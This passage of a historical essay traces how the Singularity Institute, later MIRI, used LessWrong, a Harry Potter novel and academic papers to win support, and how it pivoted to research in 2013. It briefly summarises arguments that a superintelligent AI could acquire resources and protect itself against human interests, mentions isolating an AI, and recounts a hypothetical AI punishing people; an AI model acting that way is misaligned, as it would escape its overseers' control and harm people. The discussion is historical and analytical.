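Readers who wanted to do more could go to meetups, which by 2011 were happening in London, near San Francisco and elsewhere. The Institute's staff sometimes came. Someone who had only read about these ideas could meet others who took them seriously, and perhaps learn that the Institute was looking for people.

A few readers went to live with the staff. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong users moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects related to existential risk. That winter the Institute began accepting visitors year-round. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* invited readers to work on subjects such as decision theory, or on an online tool for estimating when AI might arrive, and said the visit might change how they thought. By the end of 2010 the Institute listed 27 Visiting Fellows, with ties to universities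 including Harvard, Cambridge and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

The programme cost about $15,000 a month, which would come to $180,000 over a year, more than a third of the Institute's expenses at the time. Its staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations, but did not explain how they had worked this out. If some of these donors would have given anyway, the programme's net cost was higher than the staff thought. The donations may, however, have been the least important result. A former visitor felt that the main benefit was joining a network of people, which would make it easier to help later.

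In the summer of 2011 the Institute replaced the fellowships with a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp". It then moved the teaching to a separate non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Julia Galef, Anna Salamon and others founded in 2012. CFAR ran workshops of a few days, where people practised techniques such as imagining that a plan has already failed and asking what went wrong. The separation made sense because someone could learn to plan better without having to hear about AI. It partly ended in late 2016, when CFAR announced that it would concentrate on helping to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter of 2009 had feared roughly this outcome for a project with two purposes.

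For several years, very few readers became researchers. In 2011 a LessWrong user told the staff that all of Yudkowsky's blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Carl Shulman replied that more and more people with great talent in mathematics and computer science were expressing interest, and that some had started doctorates in AI. But the Institute had no core team or research programme for them to join. If he was right, the essays were attracting suitable people before the Institute was ready to employ them.

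Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, worked through MIRI's reading list in 2013 and posted reviews of the textbooks on LessWrong. He joined MIRI the next year and became its executive director in 2015.

### The first-contact tally

Muehlhauser's main evidence for indirect outreach came from informally asking people how they had become involved with MIRI. He usually asked when he saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research. He then traced their involvement back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends, or anything either had produced. By the end of 2013 the novel was the most common answer and the Sequences came second. The *Timeline of the rationality community* also names the novel as the first contact for several of MIRI's larger donors.

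He only asked people who had already helped, so he could not learn how many readers had enjoyed the novel and done nothing, or had decided that an organisation connected with Harry Potter fan fiction was not serious. As an invented example, suppose 300,000 people read the novel and 30 of them went on to help MIRI, while 195 people heard its talks and two of them helped. The novel would have brought in fifteen times as many helpers, although someone who heard a talk would be about a hundred times as likely to help.

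MIRI might still be right to prefer the novel. An extra reader on the website costs almost nothing, while a talk takes up staff time, so a low success rate among readers may not matter much. But MIRI would need to know the cost of recruiting each useful person, including Yudkowsky's salary, and Muehlhauser did not try to calculate it.

The tally may also credit the novel with recruiting people who would have arrived anyway. A mathematics student who liked rationality and science fiction in 2012 might have found LessWrong through a friend within a year or two, in which case the novel would only have sped things up. Because Muehlhauser traced people back to their first contact with MIRI's circle, someone who had read Bostrom's papers for years before picking up the novel could also count as a success for the novel.

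The tally shows that the novel could lead people to do useful things, which was not obvious in 2010. It also fits with another of Muehlhauser's observations, that when he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence at networking events, the benefits seemed negligible unless people already knew about something like effective altruism. He said MIRI was collecting better data, which he expected to change his conclusions only slightly. Later surveys of how people entered the field are more reliable than either.

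### Objections to the community

Some people who liked LessWrong worried that it was too closely tied to one organisation. One commenter told Salamon at a London meetup that the site ought to separate from the Institute, because refining "the art of human rationality" was a wonderful mission by itself. Another asked why no other cause was recruiting there, even though Yudkowsky had often said they would be welcome. His invitation was probably sincere, but newcomers who learned to reason from his essays, on a site where other admirers of the essays voted on every comment, were not in the best position to notice his mistakes.

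The private vocabulary made this worse. To "shut up and multiply", for example, means to trust a calculation about how to do the most good even when the answer feels wrong. People who work together need short names for things they discuss every day. FHI coined plenty of terms too, such as "information hazard" for true information that can do harm, but it usually defined them in papers that an outsider could look up and cite. Although Yudkowsky was concerned about inferential distance, he sometimes increased it by making up a name when psychologists already had one. He calls the mistake in Harry's number puzzle "positive bias", while most people who have studied it would say "confirmation bias". Someone who had learned the subject from him might not realise how much other research there was.

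At 250 words a minute, the Sequences take about 67 hours to read and the novel another 44. The critic in *MIRI strategy* agreed that they were good at selecting people who could think, but complained that they demanded a huge commitment. They must also have selected for people with spare time, who are more often students than professors. Another participant in that discussion thought that the novel had done well with younger people, but that MIRI now needed senior academics. Without them, junior researchers endangered their careers by working on MIRI's problems, and some were doing so as a hobby alongside a doctorate on something else.

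The readers were also alike in sex and age. In LessWrong's own 2011 survey, about nine in ten respondents were men, and the average age was in the late twenties. One user joked that Yudkowsky should write *Twilight* fan fiction next to "help with the demographics". Another suggested the title *Luminosity*, which a LessWrong regular had already used for a *Twilight* story. This narrowness was perhaps tolerable if the Institute needed only a handful of brilliant mathematicians, though the Institute would still have missed those who felt out of place. It was a more serious weakness for anyone who hoped to influence governments or the public.

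It is hard to say how much all this damaged the Institute's academic reputation. The worst episode was probably in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known about it and not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for years. This made the idea famous, and long afterwards journalists were still describing it as something rationalists feared. An AI researcher who first heard of LessWrong this way would have had little reason to read further.

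The essays and the novel also did nothing to persuade sceptics who wanted a different kind of evidence. Karnofsky had asked for impressive achievements that outsiders could recognise. One researcher working on general AI wrote under *MIRI strategy* that MIRI should give people in the field a technical argument before it made any pamphlet or video. But the Institute had so little academic standing in 2010 that a fan fiction could not have hurt it much. It had more to lose once it started trying to publish papers.

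### LessWrong and the novel since 2015

MIRI published the Sequences as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in March 2015, the month the novel ended. By then Yudkowsky and other popular writers had largely moved away from LessWrong, and the site had only a fraction of its earlier activity. A new full-time team relaunched it with new software in late 2017, and it recovered. The team became a separate organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in 2021. By July 2022 Lightcone had received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn.

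The revived site has a larger share of posts about AI. In 2009 Yudkowsky had worried that AI would crowd out everything else, and in October 2022 a member of the site's team published a post called "So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days". LessWrong, which Yudkowsky set up to prepare people for the subject of AI safety, is now one of the main places to discuss it. Researchers use the site to publish and criticise work in the field, including work that they also submit to conferences.

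The novel has also continued to attract readers. In 2018 Russian fans raised money to print about 21,000 copies of a translation, and the following year a fund for effective altruists paid $28,000 to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads. Some donors complained that this was a strange use of charitable money. The fund's reasoning was close to Muehlhauser's, with little more evidence behind it. In November 2023 Emmett Shear, a fan whose name Yudkowsky had given to a minor character, was briefly chief executive of OpenAI. His example is some evidence of who had read the book, but not of whether it had affected what they did.

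MIRI returned to direct outreach in 2023, when it decided to concentrate on policy and public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They could assume much more familiarity with AI than Yudkowsky could in 2001, because hundreds of millions of people had by then talked to one.

People still use the older essays to explain why such conversations go wrong. A LessWrong post from May 2025, about what its author learned from briefing more than 70 lawmakers on the threat from AI, links to *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. So does the announcement for a reading group on the Sequences that planned to hold its 71st session on 24 February 2026 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley.

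## Deciding whether to write papers

By early 2011 the Singularity Institute had a well-known conference, a busy website and a popular novel, but almost nothing in academic journals. Over the next year and a half its staff, supporters and critics argued about whether this mattered. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, argued both sides at different times. He eventually decided that papers were worth writing because they would make the Institute clearer and more credible to people who would never read a blog. He gave very little weight to the possibility that they would lead to new research. He was probably right, but this meant that papers could give Holden Karnofsky, the Institute's most careful critic, only part of what he wanted.

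### The case for journals

Muehlhauser argued for publishing in journals in a LessWrong post in March 2011. He had left a job in IT after the Institute accepted him as a Visiting Fellow. He estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and he thought the field had still not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from about 2001. One likely reason was that the Institute had never explained its ideas in the field's journals and language.

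He expected five benefits. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think better of an institute that published in journals. Its views would look less like those of a cult. The staff would spend less time explaining why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, because they could point to a short paper instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Able people elsewhere might start working on Friendly AI, such as the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky, or had no time for work that had not passed peer review. Finally, journals would bring criticism, some of it correct.

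Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal, so he passed on the advice of people who had. The easiest way to get published was to be a respected academic at a major university, or to write with one. Anyone else should read hundreds of articles to learn the style, use the field's existing terms, and begin by explaining what others had said about the question and why it needed another paper. The author could then send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discussed, who would probably read it because few people engage with their work directly. The author should try less prestigious journals first, and move on to a leading one such as *Noûs* after a couple of successes.

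This was sensible advice, but following it took a lot of work, and the result was uncertain. João Fabiano later looked into acceptance rates at the top five philosophy journals and thought 3–5% was a reasonable estimate. Muehlhauser himself called the reading "a godawful slog". He suggested that people who had brilliant ideas but disliked this work should find a co-author who enjoyed it.

### Translating Yudkowsky

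Muehlhauser's main example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a paper Yudkowsky had put online in 2004. In it, Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions, which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Muehlhauser imagined himself and Yudkowsky rewriting the paper for a journal.

They would first have to explain the paper's subject, which was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves well. In 2004 only about two dozen works dealt with this question, under competing names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics". The authors would cite these works, choose one of the names and define it.

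They would then have to deal with the word "volition". Yudkowsky explains it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, the person's decision is to take box A but their volition is to take box B. Philosophers could already say that the person wants the diamond as an end, wants box A only as a means to it, and would want box B if fully informed. There was a large literature on such "informed desires", and a referee would expect a paper to use its vocabulary.

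The translation also exposed a problem with the argument. Yudkowsky uses "extrapolation" both for correcting a mistake about the boxes and for working out what people would want if they had grown up closer together or become more like the people they wished to be. The second kind could change people's ends as well as their means, so someone might stop caring about diamonds altogether. It is easy to justify giving people the box they would have chosen if they had known where the diamond was, but giving them what a changed version of themselves would want needs a further argument about which changes are improvements.

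The exercise soon proved useful. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on LessWrong, searched for the philosophers' terms and found that some of his own objections to Yudkowsky's proposal were standard objections to theories of this type. One well-known worry about such theories is that fully informing a person might change them so much that their new preferences would be a poor guide to what was good for the person they had been. Dai asked what Yudkowsky had added to the existing theories. Muehlhauser did not know whether Yudkowsky had solved their problems, and admitted that he had tried to read the paper several times without fully understanding it. He was keen enough to leave his job for the Institute, and a busy professor was unlikely to try as hard to understand one of its central papers.

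Yudkowsky agreed that the paper needed rewriting, but he was unenthusiastic about journals. He suggested that after publishing in one, he would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas. He had started reading a paper by David Sobel, one of the main philosophers writing on informed desire, and given up after a couple of pages. Several readers disagreed with him about academic philosophy in general, and Muehlhauser found it much easier to understand than "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".

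Yudkowsky also thought the Institute needed to reach only the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence, so he saw little reason to write for philosophers. Muehlhauser replied that those researchers read journals such as *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, which expected much the same style.

The most practical obstacle was that, according to Yudkowsky, only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and Yudkowsky was busy with a book. Muehlhauser's arrival partly solved this. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a chapter for an academic volume, recommends "ideal preference theories" as a promising approach to machine ethics. Philosophers use this name for the family of theories that includes Yudkowsky's proposal.

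### Second thoughts

Within weeks of his first post, Muehlhauser published another, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He had learned of some "pretty good reasons" for the opposite view, and listed four in a sentence or two each.

One argument against writing for journals was that articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints (papers posted online before publication), seemed to have had more attention and influence than journal articles. But Bostrom's preprints generally went on to appear in journals, so he did not have to choose between the two. A mathematician commented that people in his field were somewhat more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had accepted it. Another reader checked Google Scholar and found that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* already had more citations than his much older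 online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. Citations mostly measure academic attention, which was the kind the Singularity Institute lacked.

Muehlhauser also thought that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. A reader asked how much more it would take to make an article fit for a journal if the Institute was going to write it anyway. It might take fairly little for a well-referenced article, but it would take a great deal for one of Yudkowsky's essays, because somebody would have to do all the reading.

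Journals could also make publishing difficult, through biased referees and a dislike of novelty, for example. One reader replied that a paper usually comes back from referees with detailed criticisms and is much better by the time it appears. Another pointed to Grigori Perelman, who had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, online without submitting it to a journal. He was a poor model for the Institute because he already had a reputation, and even he became eligible for the million-dollar prize only after the proof had stood for some years in peer-reviewed form.

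Muehlhauser's remaining reason was that the Institute could collaborate with established academics and influence them, as Shulman had been doing. This might spread the ideas while using few of the Institute's resources. But Shulman usually appeared only in the acknowledgements of the resulting papers, where few donors would notice him, so the Institute gained little of the credibility that Muehlhauser had wanted in March. One reader proposed that FHI publish in journals while the Singularity Institute did other things. This had some appeal, although in 2011 FHI was only beginning to make AI a core part of its research.

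A reader asked Muehlhauser whether he would argue for these points as fully as he had for the opposite view, and he said he probably would not take the time. In December, a month after becoming director, he told LessWrong users in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) that the shortage of journal papers had once been his largest concern about the Institute, but that he changed his mind when he learned why it did not push harder for them.

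The Institute's position was not very consistent. In February its staff had told Karnofsky that they were pushing to publish in traditional journals, partly as a challenge to themselves. They seem to have wanted the papers without being willing to give up much for them. This already had a downside. In the discussion before the December session, one of the Institute's defenders reported that David Chalmers considered its work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that it had not done more to tell academic philosophers about it.

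### Vance's objections

In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, published the fullest case against papers. Vance accepted that they might be worth publishing for prestige or to satisfy funders, but argued that they were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied the same month that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

| Vance's objection | Muehlhauser's reply |
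|---|---|
| Papers take months or years to appear. | The Institute posts most of its papers online as soon as they are written. |
| Journals often charge outsiders $30 or more for an article. | The Institute and Bostrom put their papers online for free. |
| Almost nobody reads academic publications. | Far more people read the papers on the two institutes' websites than in the journals. |
| Papers rarely persuade anyone of a philosophical argument. | Papers strongly influenced many of the people working on existential risk. |
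| Papers have no prestige outside a small part of society. | The Institute cares unusually much about that part. |
| It is hard to get people to read papers. | It is harder to get them to read the Sequences. |
| Academia rewards conformity. | Plenty of journals would probably publish the Institute's kind of paper. |
| The community did not come from academia. | Several important people came to it through papers. |
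| The ideas were developed in conversation and on mailing lists. | So are the ideas in every new area of research. |
| Authors state a conclusion and then defend it, which does not favour the truth. | He did not answer this. |
| Referees are strict and unreliable. | This is sometimes a problem, but authors can ignore bad advice or try another journal. |

Other readers replied to the point about conclusions that although an abstract comes first on the page, researchers normally write it last, when they know their results. The worry is more reasonable for philosophical papers, whose authors often know what they want to defend before they start.

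Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what a paper was for. Muehlhauser agreed with Vance that papers were a bad place to discuss Friendly AI, and said that almost no such discussion happened in them. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano, and they had covered more ground than they could have in a 20-page paper because they shared a lot of background that nobody had written down. Vance added that only a few people could take part in conversations like this, and that they left no record for anyone else. Vance favoured a wiki on AI risk, which Muehlhauser also liked.

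He wanted papers for other reasons. He thought they would interest clever people whom methods that took fewer resources did not reach, including busy people who used peer review to decide what to read. They would save the staff from explaining the same ideas to each newcomer in person, and would bring the Institute some prestige. They would also show outsiders that it could do serious research, which reporting that it had written some blog posts that month would not do. Writing them would force the staff to write more clearly and connect their claims to the evidence. He later noticed that he had not thought to list original research as a purpose.

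Vance asked why, if most people read the papers on the Institute's website, it did not just publish well-organised articles there with proper references. Muehlhauser replied that such articles took more effort than Vance supposed. Yudkowsky found that sort of writing very difficult, and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" had no citations, although philosophers had discussed similar questions for centuries. Once somebody had done that work, turning the article into a paper would take little more effort. This is a good answer for articles that a journal is likely to accept easily.

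This answer is weaker for articles that require long disputes with referees. Vance knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to get something published. Muehlhauser said that students had to put up with this for their careers, but the Institute could give up on any journal that demanded 30 hours of pointless revisions. Giving up on demanding journals would also lose the Institute some of the prestige it hoped to gain, however. Muehlhauser already expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, might reject an article by him and Bostrom for being too philosophical.

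The time lag has since become a stronger argument against journals, but not against writing papers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, partly because traditional peer review is too slow for the field. This is close to what Muehlhauser said the Institute was doing in 2012.

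Vance's doubts about conformity were harder to dismiss. Muehlhauser conceded that academia restricted what people could say and, to some extent, how they could say it. He argued that the Institute wrote only certain things as papers and kept the rest elsewhere. This protected the research, but it meant academics would see only the more conventional part of it.

### Who had been persuaded by papers

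Vance could not recall ever being convinced of an informal philosophical argument by an academic paper, and asked who had joined the community because of a paper. Muehlhauser said he was gradually surveying the people who mattered most in reducing existential risk. He said that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" had hugely influenced many of them.

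He could not share most of this evidence because he had not asked the people concerned for permission. He named only Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who he thought had both come to the subject through Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". They were impressive examples, and they look more so now. Beckstead, then a doctoral student in philosophy, later worked at Open Philanthropy, and Matheny went on to run the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Both examples are evidence that Bostrom's paper was influential, but they do not show that papers by the Singularity Institute would have had a similar effect.

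The survey, like Muehlhauser's later first-contact tally, left out everyone who had read the papers and was not persuaded. The tally put the Harry Potter novel and the Sequences at the top, but the two results may be compatible, since a person could arrive through the novel and still get their main convictions from a paper.

One reader said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, partly because they were peer-reviewed but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained. In a later discussion, another recalled dismissing Yudkowsky's ideas for years because of his writing style, and taking the risks from AI seriously only when Bostrom wrote about them. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that clear writing did at least as much as peer review to win readers over.

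Vance also suspected that people who refused to read something because it had not passed peer review would usually have found another reason not to take the Institute seriously. Muehlhauser replied that famous scientists received several supposed unifications of physics every month and needed a quick way to choose among them. This explains why scientists would use peer review as a filter, but not how they would treat a paper that passed it, which Vance could not check without the rest of his survey.

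### Karnofsky's critique

While the Institute's supporters debated what papers were for, Karnofsky was asking for evidence that it deserved any money. He had been looking into the Institute since at least June 2010, when he wrote on the GiveWell blog that he would attend that summer's Summit and was open to changing his mind in either direction.

In his interview with the staff the following February, he said they should hold themselves accountable to something other than their own intuitions. He suggested that if they had rare insights into AI, they could develop something harmless and useful along the way, such as software for translation or speech recognition. The staff feared that publishing knowledge of how to build AI would help someone build an unfriendly one first. The same fear applied to technical papers, although neither Muehlhauser nor Vance included it in his list of reasons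 against journals. To prove their competence, the staff instead proposed a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on confusing everyday subjects such as nutrition.

Jaan Tallinn tried to give Karnofsky the kind of endorsement he wanted. In their published conversation (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence. Looks had told a conference at Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This was praise from a relevant expert, but a single remark was weak evidence about the Institute.

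In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong. He still thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but argued that donors would probably do more for the Institute's mission by withholding their money than by giving it. He had three main objections to the Institute's case.

Karnofsky thought that even an AI with supposedly Friendly goals would be extremely dangerous. If the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the fate of the world depended on it. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover a mistake in the proof, or in their definition of "secure".

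Karnofsky also argued that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, while an agent would work out the route and then drive the car. He thought that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, so even a very intelligent machine could just display its answers, and people could use it to study how to make an agent safe. Some supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to apply the Institute's theory of Friendliness.

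Finally, he thought AI would probably develop in a way nobody had foreseen, and he saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or unimportant. In his conversation with Tallinn, he had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. The Institute claimed unusual insight into rationality but had few achievements to show for it. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on AI. It published little for the number of people it employed, and its core staff seemed more interested in LessWrong posts and rationality training than in Friendly AI. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that these complaints were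 generally either correct or ones the Institute had failed to answer in clear writing.

### What papers could have shown Karnofsky

Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of public replies that the Institute had officially approved, and said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

Replies to Karnofsky did not have to be papers, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both answered him on LessWrong within a few months. Academic form also did not guarantee that an argument would meet his objections. Supporters had sent him to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Salamon, as the clearest statement of the Institute's position. It covered machines that only answer questions in just a couple of sentences, citing the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on isolating an AI. Karnofsky looked that paper up and found that it assumed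 a machine with goals of its own, which was the assumption he was questioning. The citation at least helped him find the gap in the argument, which would have been much harder in a million words of blog posts.

Papers could have done more to meet Karnofsky's complaint that the Singularity Institute avoided outside tests. Referees are independent of the author and can reject a paper, so acceptance by a good journal is a modest endorsement. But Karnofsky had doubted in 2011 whether publications in philosophy were relevant, and in his critique he gave "publish more papers" as an example of a goal too vague to measure. He would probably have wanted to know which journals accepted the papers and whether AI researchers used them.

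Papers were weaker evidence of the exceptional ability he was looking for. A paper that explains existing ideas well shows that its author can write and has read the literature, but that is true of many competent academics. When Muehlhauser defended the Institute's record that summer, he cited the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit. The Institute had more peer-reviewed publications on the way in 2012 than in all previous years combined, but he did not centre his case on them.

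Some of the disagreement was about how to treat tiny probabilities rather than about publication. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had mainly argued that the goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and so did the Institute's own staff when he interviewed them. Papers could have settled this dispute only by persuading him that the probability was not tiny.

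A technical result that AI researchers recognised as important would have come much closer to what Karnofsky wanted. It would have been an achievement that qualified outsiders had tested, and it might have brought endorsements. But the Institute would have had to do the research first, and in 2012 it had no core team to do it.

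## Turning an outreach organisation into a research institute

The Singularity Institute changed direction twice between 2011 and 2013. In 2011–2012 it wrote more papers explaining its existing ideas, largely to gain credibility. In 2013, as MIRI, it cut back on such papers and on public outreach to work on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Only the second change was an attempt to produce the kind of technical result that might have satisfied Karnofsky.

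### Basic repairs

Muehlhauser became executive director seven months after arriving as an intern, and he had no management experience. He later wrote that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the Institute from the inside.

The Institute had no working donor database and hardly any record of what its main projects cost, and its bookkeeping did not follow its accountant's advice. It did not notice the theft that Karnofsky criticised until the money was gone. By May 2012 three or four people regularly checked the accounts, and the Institute had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. Muehlhauser had also introduced monthly progress reports and work logs for all staff. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked them for advice before.

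Muehlhauser said that many of the improvements came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running non-profits. Although the Institute taught rationality, he blamed the delay in making them on "a gap in general rationality" more than on a shortage of money. Yudkowsky replied that he had always known he could not run the Institute himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. Donors had funded the Institute until it found Muehlhauser.

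Muehlhauser built on the work of Amy Willey, who had introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports in 2010. A commenter who had worked with several small charities thought the Institute had been about as badly run as most of them are before they hire professional managers. That may well be right, but unlike most small charities, the Institute asked donors to trust its judgement about the survival of humanity.

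### Papers as a kind of outreach

The Singularity Institute published its *Strategic Plan* in August 2011, while Michael Vassar was still president, so the turn to papers began before Muehlhauser took over. The plan's top priority for the following year was "public-facing research". The Institute expected this research to make some direct progress on its mission and to improve its credibility, which would help it raise money and work with talented researchers.

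The plan had separate headings for solving research problems and for attracting people and money. Academic papers that would "spread our message" came under the second heading, along with LessWrong, the Summit and media interviews. The Institute seems to have thought of papers mainly as outreach to a more demanding audience. Its plans for spending extra money were more ambitious about research. If donations rose by $500,000 a year, it would hire two full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for students who did well in mathematics and computing olympiads.

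Muehlhauser reviewed the plan a year later and thought the Institute was a bit behind, largely because it had put so much work into launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It had done little to estimate the current risk from AI, and Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold. One donor had failed to pay a pledge of $46,000. But Muehlhauser thought the Institute had done exceptionally well on papers. He also wrote that supporters were anxious to see less movement-building and more research on Friendly AI, and that he had been fighting for this since he became director. So he already had the turn to mathematics in mind while the Institute was writing explanatory papers.

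### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

The most visible products of this period were four chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic volume from Springer. Staff wrote three, and a research associate, Joshua Fox, co-wrote the fourth with Roman Yampolskiy. One of the staff chapters was the abridged version of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk, so only three were new.

The Institute's main statement of its case, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", began as a joint project with FHI. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) proposed to explain as briefly as possible what assumptions would make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supported those assumptions and why such an explosion would matter. By the time the chapter was finished, Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as Salamon's co-author.

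Muehlhauser and Salamon begin by arguing that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They accept that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, so they do not offer a date. They consider what might speed up progress, such as cheaper computing, more data and a better understanding of the brain, and what might slow it down, such as a collapse of society or a shortage of easy discoveries.

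They then argue that if people build human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. A program can run on more or faster hardware, while the size of a brain is limited by the skull. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a new researcher, but anyone with enough computers could copy a program in minutes. A program's designers, or the program itself, could also edit its code directly. If a machine became as good at AI research as the people who built it, thousands of copies could work on improving the next version.

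Finally, they argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, because many different goals would give machines reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves. They also argue that a controlled one could do enormous good, and they recommend speeding up research that reduces the danger relative to research that increases it.

The step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI is probably the hardest to establish. Each improvement might be harder than the last, and progress could then slow even with thousands of artificial researchers. Muehlhauser and Salamon could offer little more than general considerations here. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on empirical evidence about AI research and concludes that if AI automated the research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing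 returns.

The editors of *The Singularity Hypothesis* published replies to many of the chapters, which gave the Institute some of the academic criticism that Muehlhauser had hoped for. Robin Hanson, replying to this chapter, argued that the problem had little to do with AI in particular. When the world changes faster, people live to see more conflict between their own values and those of later generations, whether those generations are human or machine. This is a reasonable point about gradual change, but people usually survive such conflicts, and Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that humanity would survive one with a superintelligence.

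### Did 2012 beat all earlier years?

Readers can use the lists in *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 LessWrong post, to check Muehlhauser's claim that the year would bring more peer-reviewed publications than all earlier years combined.

The Institute's staff and research associates had five peer-reviewed publications from 2000 to 2011 and expected eight in 2012. Staff alone had four and expected four more, so even the forecast for 2012 only matched their total for the previous twelve years. The Springer book was then delayed until 2013, as was a Cambridge handbook with a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The updated post lists four staff publications and four by associates for 2012, the same totals as the forecast, although some of the publications were not in it.

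The staff figure is also rather generous. Kaj Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the four staff papers, and the Institute hired him as a research fellow only in late 2012. Carl Shulman and Bostrom wrote the fourth. One of Sotala's papers was the study of AI predictions that Armstrong presented at the 2012 Summit. Peer review did not catch an error in that study's dataset. The Singularity Institute's newsletter announcing the study now carries a note that the findings rest on this error and that readers should not rely on them.

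The claim was therefore true only in its loosest form, which compared eight publications with five. Output did increase, but from a very low base, and the eight did not include the chapters that best explained the Institute's views.

### Dropping the Singularity

In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz spent a week at the Institute's Berkeley headquarters working on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The workshop was mostly an experiment to find out how tractable the problem was and how large a team should be, but the four thought they had produced enough for one to three papers.

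The next month Muehlhauser told supporters that the Singularity Institute could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Twelve years of movement-building had produced a community from which it could hire researchers, if it could afford them. The institute had just sold the Summit, and CFAR had taken over the rationality training, so its small staff had fewer other duties.

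The Institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013. The sale of the Summit had made a change necessary. The word "Singularity" had helped to attract conference audiences, but mathematicians might not have wanted it on their CVs. MIRI chose the new name itself, after what it described as market research. Researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that its activities might change. MIRI therefore chose a very general name, like those of the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. It also thought that the name suited its growing interest in technical research.

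### The strategy of April 2013

After dozens of hours of planning with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) decided to put much less effort into public outreach. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. It also noted that FHI had increased its outreach on AI and that Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of a famous university, which MIRI could not match.

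MIRI also decided not to invest much more in expository research, its term for papers that explain and organise existing work. It thought these papers had been highly useful. Few people had come across them in journals or books, but thousands had read them on its website, and staff sent them to dozens of interested people each month. But the main ideas had now been explained, and two general accounts were on the way: a long survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy of proposals for handling the risk, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. More papers of the kind MIRI could easily pay for would probably add little.

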